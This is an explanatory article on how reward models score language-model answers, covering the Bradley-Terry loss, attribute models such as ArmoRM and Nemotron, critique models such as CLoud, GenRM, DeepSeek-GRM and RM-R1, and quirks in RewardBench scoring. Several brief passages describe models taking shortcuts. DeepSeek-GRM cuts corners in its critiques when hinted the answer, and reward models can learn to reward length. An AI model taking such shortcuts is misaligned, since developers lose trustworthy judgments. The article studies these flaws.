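# Benchmark accuracy of critique-writing and attribute-scoring reward models

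## Reward models, preference pairs and the claim to be tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually built from a large language model, that judges how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers use these judgments to train other language models and to choose among candidate answers. Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions.

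*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that method in three steps. First, human labellers write example answers, which the language model learns to imitate. Labellers then rank the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase the reward model's scores for its answers, minus a penalty for differing too much from the model trained in the first step. The reward model replaces the labellers in this last step because people could not grade every answer that training generates.

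A trained reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N, a developer samples N answers to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another use, filtering machine-written examples before they enter a training set.

### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

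A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels may come from a person, another model or a check, such as whether code contains a bug. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

The AI developer Skywork gives an example of a preference pair in the documentation of two of its reward models. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more, and splits the rest equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? The chosen answer divides 9 apples by 3 people and gets 3. The rejected answer divides by only the 2 siblings, gets 4.5, and gives 4 as the final result.

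Pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used test suite, counts a win whenever the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, by any margin, and reports wins as a percentage of all pairs. Random guessing gives 50%.

"Right" here means "in agreement with the label", and labels vary in quality. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some labellers, and the models predicted those labellers' preferences 72.4% of the time and other labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time. Labellers have much less room to disagree about pairs like the apples problem, where one answer contains a plain error.

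### The Bradley-Terry loss

Many reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it as follows. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be positive or negative, the probability becomes

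P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the two scores are equal. Training looks for the model parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average, over all training pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

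If both answers receive the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently prefers the rejected answer, and almost zero when it already scores the chosen answer much higher.

On the apples problem, the larger Skywork model, with 27 billion parameters, scores the correct answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5. The difference of 9.06 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999 that a judge would prefer the correct answer. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875, a difference of 22.9. Pairwise accuracy counts each result as one win. The loss depends only on differences between a model's scores, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing,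 and scores from different models can't be compared directly.

### Three kinds of reward model, one pair of answers

The Skywork models are single-score reward models. To build one, a developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, and trains the model on preference pairs, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the apples problem, the entire output is the two numbers above. Each number combines helpfulness, honesty and everything else that swayed the labellers, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out, and does not show which quality decided the score.

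An attribute reward model keeps some of that record by predicting a rating for each of several named qualities before combining the ratings. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, rates five attributes, typically between 0 and 4, and NVIDIA recommends weights for users who want a single number. The table applies those weights to illustrative ratings of the two apples answers. Its attribute descriptions follow *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, the documentation of a related model.

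| Attribute | What it covers | Weight | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall help with the prompt | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| Correctness | All relevant facts, no errors | 0.74 | 4 | 1 |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity | 0.46 | 4 | 2 |
| Complexity | Expertise needed to write it | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 6.14 | 2.10 |

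The correct answer wins by about 4 points, and a reader can see that more than half of the lead comes from correctness. A real model's ratings are seldom whole numbers. For a list of synonyms of "beautiful", the attribute model in RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1* predicted a helpfulness rating of 2.78, while the human rating was 3.

A critique reward model writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. For the apples problem, it might write that the first answer correctly counts three people, while the second leaves Jane out and then changes 4.5 to 4 without explanation. In DeepSeek-GRM, the critique model that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the text includes a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer, say 9 and 2, which a program then extracts. Other designs pass the finished critique to a layer that outputs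 a number. Reasoning reward models are critique models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before the verdict.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) make a plausible case for the extra writing in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. They argue that a conventional reward model has to do all its judging in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network. It can't write out the division again before it scores the apples answers. A model that writes a critique first can, and each word it writes becomes input for the words that follow.

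### Pointwise and pairwise judging

Reward models can also be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, comparing two answers and picking the better one. Single-score and attribute models are normally pointwise, while critique models can be either.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the pairwise form, in which the model receives instructions, the prompt and both answers, writes an evaluation comparing them, and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B". A developer who needs a number can use the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A". *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses this format, testing its judges on a short critique followed by a choice between A and B.

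To choose among 16 candidates, a pointwise judge produces 16 scores, while a pairwise judge needs 15 comparisons for a knockout tournament or 120 to compare every pair. A pairwise judge also cannot rate a single answer, and its verdict may change when the two answers swap places. A scalar model that reads one answer at a time does not have this order problem. DeepSeek-GRM might, because it reads answers together even though it scores them separately, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the order when they sample several critiques. Whole-number scores can also produce ties, such as two answers that both receive an 8, and these do not count as wins under a rule that requires the chosen answer to score strictly higher.

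### Why "scalar" does not mean "attribute"

A scalar is a single number, and "scalar reward model" is an umbrella term for models that compute a number without writing text first. It covers both single-score and attribute models, but many authors use it only for the first. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes scalar reward models as networks that assign one score to an answer and typically learn from preference pairs through losses such as Bradley-Terry, which is a description of single-score models. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues uses "discriminative" instead, and applies it both to ArmoRM, which predicts attributes, and to Eurus-RM, which does not. The October 2024 RewardBench ranking reproduced by Skywork sorts models into sequence classifiers, custom classifiers and generative models, with no category for models that rate attributes.

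The confusion can distort a comparison in either direction. When a critique model outscores a group of "scalar" baselines, the group may not include an attribute model. When a scalar model tops a ranking, it may do so because it was trained on good preference pairs, without any attribute ratings.

Some generative reward models print only a verdict. They count as critique models only if they write an assessment first.

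### The inference and its four premises

Many researchers consider the advantage of critiques established. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative reward models with "greater interpretability and accuracy" than traditional scalar ones, and attributes both to the critiques and reasoning that the generative models write. Ankner and colleagues report gains in both benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results. But according to Lambert's textbook, generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on reward model benchmarks.

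The inference is that a critique model scores higher than a scalar model on a benchmark, so writing critiques makes reward models more accurate and therefore more useful for selecting answers and training language models. It rests on four premises.

1. **The scores are comparable.** Both models must have judged the same pairs under the same scoring rule, and the overall figure must average the same parts of the test. This often fails in small ways. The original RewardBench score includes a section of older test sets at half weight, for instance, while the table that Skywork reproduces averages only the other four sections. Liu, Wang and colleagues keep results that others reported apart from results they reproduced themselves, which is a sensible precaution.

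2. **The gap exceeds measurement error.** Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 pairs and differ on 60 of them, with one model right on 35 and the other on 25. The gap is one percentage point and its standard error is about 0.8 points, so chance could easily account for it. Wrong labels add uncertainty of their own. So does the sampling of critiques, since the same model may write a different critique on a second run and reach a different verdict.

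3. **The critique causes the gap.** A critique model may start from a stronger base model than its scalar rival, learn from better data, or spend far more computation on each judgment. Computation is the hardest of these to separate out, because a critique consists of extra computation, and developers often add voting, in which they sample several critiques and combine the results. The cleanest evidence comes from training one base model on the same data with and without critiques.

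4. **Accuracy carries over to use.** Pairwise accuracy counts correct orderings on a fixed list of answers. Best-of-N depends on the single highest score among many, where one badly overrated answer can spoil the choice, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that judges which reason first are more accurate on static tests, yet often fall behind answer-only judges during training. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank answers much better than scalar models trained on the same preferences, but add little when their outputs serve as scores in reinforcement learning.

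Which of these premises matter depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two finished reward models can ignore the third, because a more accurate model is worth having regardless of why it is more accurate. A team deciding whether its next reward model should write critiques needs all four.

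## How attribute models turn ratings into one score

An attribute reward model learns from ratings, so its training data must contain a number for each quality of each answer. Preference pairs record only which answer raters preferred, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, the paper that introduced ArmoRM.

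### The HelpSteer ratings

NVIDIA collected the ratings behind many attribute models. For *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gathered 10,459 prompts and generated four answers to each with a 43-billion-parameter language model. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained. The annotators rated each answer separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers. Eight answers need eight sets of ratings, while comparing every pair would take 28 judgments.

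The ratings give some idea of what the annotators meant by "helpful". Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63), and weakly with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). The four attributes accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The team wanted a separate verbosity rating because a model trained only on preferences can learn to reward length for its own sake.

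Annotators for these data are told to rate verbosity by how wordy an answer is for its prompt, so two equally long answers can receive different ratings. In one example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2.

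Those guidelines come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a smaller, more carefully built data set of 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. At least three annotators rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 as the team clarified the instructions and removed unreliable annotators. It rose again to 0.79 when the team dropped the answers that annotators still disagreed on, though part of this gain comes from leaving out hard cases.

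Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in the new data, so the two ratings are nearly interchangeable. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell to 0.06.

### NVIDIA's reward models and their fixed weights

To build Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA took a base model with 340 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this design, and NVIDIA used it for a smaller model built on Llama 3 70B as well. Training makes two passes through HelpSteer2 and minimises the mean squared error,

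loss = (1/5) · Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − human ratingₖ)²

where k runs over the five attributes.

NVIDIA gives two main reasons for preferring this loss to Bradley-Terry. One is length: a model that has to predict verbosity separately should find it easier to keep verbosity out of its helpfulness rating. The other concerns comparisons between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt x, so it cannot distinguish a score r(x, y) from

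r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is any amount that depends on the prompt alone. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Ratings have a fixed scale, which helps a developer who wants to discard every training example below some threshold.

Both reasons are plausible, but the scores in *HelpSteer2* are better evidence about the data than about the loss. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model with the same settings on each generation of ratings. It scored 66.1 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2. Both datasets rate the same five attributes, so the gap of almost 23 points must come from the prompts, the answers and the quality of the ratings. Moving from the 70B base to the 340B base added another 3.2 points, bringing the score to 92.0. NVIDIA compared the two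 losses on matched data only later, in its HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* presents the reward model that followed, which combines both losses and scored 94.1 with about a fifth of the 340B model's parameters.

To get a single number, NVIDIA takes the weighted sum from the apples example:

score = Σₖ wₖ · predicted ratingₖ

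The apples table shows the weights for the 340B model. For the 70B model they are 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.40 for verbosity. In both models, the complexity weight more than offsets the verbosity penalty, so an answer that gains one point in each scores higher overall, by 0.14 on the 340B model and 0.15 on the 70B model.

Wang and colleagues say the weights came from "a search for optimal weights". For the 70B model, they also used a simpler score, with the same weights for the first three attributes and none for the others. They chose it because it best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench's prompts. Five weights are too few to fit 2,985 test pairs individually, so the advantage from tuning is probably small. Still, accuracy measured on the test used for tuning is a slightly optimistic estimate of accuracy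 elsewhere.

### ArmoRM: regression on a frozen network

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, sets its weights separately for each prompt instead of using fixed weights. A request for help with a weapon, for example, needs a large weight on safety, while a maths problem does not.

Its starting point, or backbone, is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a single-score Llama-3 8B model already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Xiong and colleagues discard its output layer and keep the rest. For a prompt x and an answer y, the network then produces a long vector of numbers, f(x, y), its internal state at the last token of the answer. The backbone stays frozen, meaning that later training doesn't change it.

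The next step is a linear regression from this vector to 19 ratings, which the paper calls objectives:

r(x, y) = Wᵀ f(x, y), with W chosen to minimise the average of ‖Wᵀ f(x, y) − human or machine ratings‖²

The ratings come from eight data sets with roughly 585,000 examples. HelpSteer supplies five attributes. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, supplies five more, including honesty and truthfulness. Another five concern code, one covers safety, and the last three are overall scores from other data sets. Wang and colleagues rescale all ratings to lie between 0 and 1. No example has all 19 ratings, so the regression ignores the missing ones. They also treat HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's as separate objectives, because different judges applied different rules. The backbone is frozen, so an ordinary processor could run the regression.

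### The verbosity penalty and the gate

Most of the 19 objectives turned out to correlate with verbosity. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity from each objective i:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity, with λᵢ chosen so that Corr(r′ᵢ, r_verbosity) = 0

For Corr, ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, so finding λᵢ generally requires a numerical search. With Pearson correlation, the solution would be λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity), the slope from regressing rᵢ on r_verbosity. The objectives that rise most steeply with verbosity get the largest penalties.

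The penalty targets the model's own verbosity rating rather than the number of words, and it brings the correlation to zero only on the reference data, UltraFeedback. Some correlation may remain on other prompts. The method also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if longer answers in the reference data were better, the penalty removes that signal too.

A small network called the gate then sets the weights. Its input is f(x), the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. It outputs one weight gᵢ(x) per objective, and the final score is

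R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y), where every gᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ gᵢ = 1

The gate's input contains only the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. The weights also can't be negative, so without the separate penalty the gate could not lower an answer's score for verbosity.

The gate learns from preference pairs, while the backbone and the regression layer stay as they are. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one addition:

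loss = −log σ(β · (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

The factor β magnifies the small differences between scores. It starts at 100 and changes during training. When the chosen answer leads by 0.1, multiplying that lead by 100 raises the probability that a judge prefers the answer from 0.52 to more than 0.9999. The roughly one million training pairs come from ten data sets.

The documentation from RLHFlow, which published the model, shows the resulting weights for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". After the penalty, the three largest in absolute value are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. A reader can see exactly how the score is calculated, but the largest weight is for code complexity, which has nothing to do with synonyms. This suggests that the gate uses whatever combination of objectives predicts preferences, whether or not their names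 fit the request.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, and the gate gives weight only to helpfulness and correctness. Answer A is short and scores 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.7 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity. Answer B is long and scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity. These numbers are invented.

With equal weights and no penalty, A scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and B scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, so B ranks higher. With both penalties set to 0.3, A loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from each rating, which leaves 0.54 and 0.64 and a score of 0.59. B loses 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from each, which leaves 0.63 and 0.33 and a score of 0.48, so A now ranks higher.

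| Penalty on each rating | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on correctness | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.21 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.39 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |

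With equal weights, B loses once the average penalty passes 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14. The gate can reverse this by giving helpfulness more weight. At a penalty of 0.3, B wins if helpfulness gets more than 77.5% of the weight, compared with 25% without a penalty. Each answer's ratings are the same in every row, so an attribute model can rate each quality perfectly and still pick the wrong answer because of how it combines the ratings.

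### What ArmoRM's RewardBench result supports

Wang and colleagues published these RewardBench results in June 2024. The overall score counts the older test sets, called Prior Sets, at half weight.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| ArmoRM, Llama-3 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
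| HelpSteer2 model, Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 84.2 |
| ArmoRM's Bradley-Terry backbone | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |

ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a 340B model, which is about 40 times its size. The larger model leads by more than 10 points on Chat Hard, where the better answer is difficult to spot, but ArmoRM offsets most of that lead with higher scores on Reasoning and Prior Sets. ArmoRM's gate was trained on pairs from the same sources as some of those tests, including two of the collections used in Prior Sets.

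ArmoRM beats the backbone by 5.4 points, which is the more informative comparison. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the design of ArmoRM and its gate. However, ArmoRM also differs from the backbone in its regression onto ratings, its verbosity penalty, and the extra data used in both stages of training. Wang and colleagues do not test versions with any one of these differences, or the gate, removed.

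The verbosity penalty seems to explain at least part of the pattern of gains. ArmoRM gained 11.7 points on Chat Hard and lost 2.5 on Chat. The rejected answers are longer on average in four of the six sets that make up Chat Hard, while the chosen answers are much longer in two of the three largest sets in Chat. Penalizing verbosity would help on those four sets and hurt on those two, whatever the other objectives contributed. It would not explain the gain of 10.9 points on Reasoning, where the code pairs differ by only a few characters.

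For a given prompt, the gate's weights are fixed and every objective is a linear function of f(x, y), so ArmoRM's final score is also a linear function of f(x, y), as the backbone's original score was. The information ArmoRM needed to score 5.4 points higher was therefore already in the frozen network, and the new parts only extract it differently. Another way to extract it would be to train a gate of the same size on the same million pairs, with 19 unnamed directions in place of the 19 human-readable objectives. If that model also reached 89, the attributes would be making ArmoRM's score readable but not more accurate.

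### Why later tables give ArmoRM 90.4

Later tables list ArmoRM at about 90.4, although the model itself did not change. Leaving out Prior Sets raised its score by 1.8 points, and a correction to the Safety section then lowered it by 0.4. The original calculation was

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

while the four main sections alone average 90.8, the figure that *HelpSteer2* prints for ArmoRM. By the same rule, the 340B model rises from 89.3 to 92.0 and the Bradley-Terry backbone from 83.6 to 84.7.

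The 0.4-point drop comes from fixing an error in RewardBench's code. The Safety section includes 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and weights each group by its size. The code had the two sizes reversed. *Update src/constants.py* (natolambert, 2024) fixed this and added a note that the two "were accidentally swapped until 9 Sept 2024".

Lambert and colleagues published results for each group, so the scores can be recalculated. ArmoRM got 100% on the prompts it should refuse and 87.2% on the harmless ones, so the error had given too much weight to its better result. With the correct group sizes, its Safety score drops from 92.2 to 90.5 and its four-section average from 90.8 to 90.4. Other models' scores rise. UltraRM-13b, which did much better on the harmless prompts than on those it should refuse, goes from 54.3 to 58.0 on Safety.

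The 340B model scores higher than ArmoRM whenever the same rule applies to both June 2024 results, but a table that compared ArmoRM's later 90.4 with the 340B model's original 89.3 would rank ArmoRM first.

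## How critique models turn text into a score

Anyone with an attribute model's ratings and weights can recompute its score with a formula, but a critique is prose, so a developer who wants to rank answers has to turn it into a number or at least a choice. CLoud, the Critique-out-Loud model, computes the number with an extra output layer that takes the finished critique as input. GenRM uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. DeepSeek-GRM writes the number in its text, and RM-R1 writes the letter of the better answer instead of a number.

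This choice affects how a developer can train the model. The Bradley-Terry loss needs a score that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. An output layer provides such a score, but a digit written in text can only stay the same or jump to another number. Models that write their score or verdict therefore learn by imitating examples or through reinforcement learning, which requires only a signal of whether the result was right.

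### CLoud: a critique, then a reward head

CLoud keeps the layer that predicts the next word and adds a second one, the reward head, beside it. Given a prompt x and one answer y, the model first samples a critique c and then computes

score = r(x, y, c)

Each answer gets its own critique, so CLoud never compares two answers directly.

To build the training data, Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public collections and sampled two answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the better answer and critiqued both, giving step-by-step feedback on what each got right and wrong. Training then takes three steps.

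1. The model learns to write critiques by imitating those of the 405B model.
2. The model writes its own critique of every answer in the data set, and these replace the 405B model's critiques.
3. The developers add the reward head and train it together with the rest of the model.

The loss in the last step is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ · (critique-writing loss)

where the plus sign marks the chosen answer and its critique, and the minus sign marks the rejected answer and its critique. The left-hand term is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added to the input. The other term rewards the model for reproducing the critiques in the data set, and λ sets its weight. Without it, training on scores could erode the model's ability to write critiques, since both output layers share one network.

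Replacing the critiques matters because CLoud runs without the 405B model, so the reward head has to work with critiques the smaller model writes. Suppose the 405B model's critiques nearly always point out that the wrong apples answer leaves out Jane. A head trained on them could learn to follow the critique's conclusion and ignore the answer. The smaller model makes more mistakes, and the head would repeat them. Training on the smaller model's own critiques exposes the head to these mistakes, so it can learn how much to rely on the critiques. Ankner and colleagues tested models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both were less accurate when their heads were trained on the 405B model's critiques instead.

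The loss doesn't require the score to agree with the critique. The reward head could give a high score after a harsh critique, so a reader can't treat the critique as a full explanation of the score.

### GenRM: the probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, do without the extra layer. Their model, GenRM, checks solutions to problems that have a right answer, such as school mathematics. It receives the problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and GenRM takes one of these as its score:

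score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

The probability of "Yes" is more useful for ranking than the printed word. Even if GenRM outputs "Yes" for all 16 candidate solutions, a developer can still rank one with a probability of 0.97 above one with 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues train GenRM with ordinary next-word prediction, using "Yes" as the target after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. Each label applies to a single solution, so the method needs no preference pairs. They also train the model to write correct solutions, since learning to solve problems may help it check them.

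This direct version writes no assessment, so it is not a critique model. The version called GenRM-CoT is one. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written-out reasoning.) It receives the instruction "Let's verify step by step", writes a rationale that checks the solution line by line, and only then answers the yes-or-no question:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale, question)

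Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the rationales for training GenRM on school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues discarded the rationales that reached the wrong verdict. Because a guess is right half the time, this filter alone would have kept many poor rationales, so they also gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer when it wrote them, which makes errors easier to find. They left the reference out of GenRM's training input because GenRM has no reference solution when it is in use.

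In one example from the GenRM-CoT paper, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. A conventional classifier scored the wrong solution at 0.999. GenRM-CoT recalculated the bundle price, found the mismatch and gave an average score of 0.0015 across its rationales. On a harder algebra problem, where the solution contained a small error, the average was 0.438, so a good share of the rationales probably missed it.

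### DeepSeek-GRM: scores inside the text

The prompt for DeepSeek-GRM lists four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describes what high and low scores on each mean. The model then writes additional criteria for the specific request, with percentage weights, followed by an analysis of the answers and a whole-number score for each answer. Liu and colleagues call the criteria "principles". For a request to review behavioural neuroscience using analogies, the model weighted the depth of the analogies at 30%, coverage at 30%, clarity at 20% and engagement at 20%. It scored the two answers 8 and 9.

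These weights resemble those of an attribute model, but no program uses them to calculate the overall scores. The model generates those scores as text, so they may not match the stated weights. Liu and colleagues found that poorly chosen weights caused some of the model's wrong judgments.

GPT-4o did not judge answers more accurately when it used principles it had written itself, but its accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues kept only principles that had already led to correct scores. They therefore train their model in two stages to write principles and critiques together.

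**Rejective fine-tuning** teaches the format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each set of answers three times. The developers discard every output that fails to give the best answer the highest score. They also drop any set that the model judged correctly all three times, because it is too easy to teach much. For some hard sets the model rarely finds the best answer, so the developers also try naming it in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. Given this hint, the model sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The training data for this stage combine 186,000 of the filtered outputs with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

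**Reinforcement learning** follows, on 237,000 examples. The model writes new principles, critiques and scores, and a program compares the scores with the label:

reward = +1 if the best answer has strictly the highest score, −1 otherwise

A tie therefore gets a reward of −1. Some training examples contain only one answer, which the model must mark as correct or incorrect. For these, the model gets +1 if its mark matches the label.

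The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. DeepSeek-GRM uses groups of four. If three outputs are right and earn 1 each, and one is wrong and earns -1, the average reward is 0.5. Each right output is then 0.5 above the average, and the wrong one is 1.5 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, then makes the right outputs more probable and the wrong one less probable. If all four outputs earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

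Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as scores of 7 and 6, so this stage does not calibrate the gap between scores. It also does not check the critique. A program can extract the scores only if the model keeps to the format, so Liu and colleagues use a strong penalty to stop the model from drifting away from the starting model. With weaker penalties, the model's judgments tended to collapse on a few types of prompt.

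### RM-R1: rubrics for chat, solutions for reasoning

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a pairwise judge that first classifies each task as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning tasks include mathematics, code and problems that need several steps of inference, while chat covers open conversation, rewriting and safety questions.

For a chat task, RM-R1 writes and justifies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. It then compares the two answers on each criterion and names the better one. For a reasoning task, such as the apples problem, it first solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. Chen and colleagues reason that correctness matters most on such tasks, so a list of general criteria adds little. However, an error in the model's own solution can lead it to reject a correct answer.

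One chat example for RM-R1 asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. One answer is a bare list of 11 symptoms, while the other explains seven and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. RM-R1's critique describes two items on the bare list, skin lesions and vision loss, as not typical of the disease. The model picks the longer answer, which matches the label. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight, so the objection to vision loss is doubtful.

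The standard version starts from a Qwen-2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. It is first trained by distillation, learning to imitate the output of stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for about 8,700 pairs, roughly 12% of the training data, and about a quarter of its first attempts reached the wrong verdict. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the failed attempt and the correct verdict, and wrote a corrected judgment. The model is then trained on another 64,000 pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and generates seven outputs per pair. Each output earns a reward of +1 for the right letter and −1 otherwise.

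Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to help the model generalise, because a model trained only to imitate examples tends to overfit to patterns in them. They include distillation because reinforcement learning alone often fails to discover good rubrics for chat, particularly in smaller models. A version trained without distillation judged the sickle-cell answers mainly on relevance and organisation, and picked the bare list.

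Some RM-R1 models instead start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned from long reasoning examples. These versions skip the distillation stage and use a shorter prompt that doesn't tell them to sort the task or write a rubric. Their results are therefore evidence about reasoning before a verdict in general, but only weak evidence about the value of rubrics or sorting.

### A second pass over the answers

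A judge that considers every criterion at once may examine none of them closely. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this "judgment diffusion" and propose a two-turn model called branch-and-rethink. In the first turn, the model selects a few of nine fixed criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers using those notes and writes its verdict. On one test suite, it selected an average of 2.5 criteria per pair of answers.

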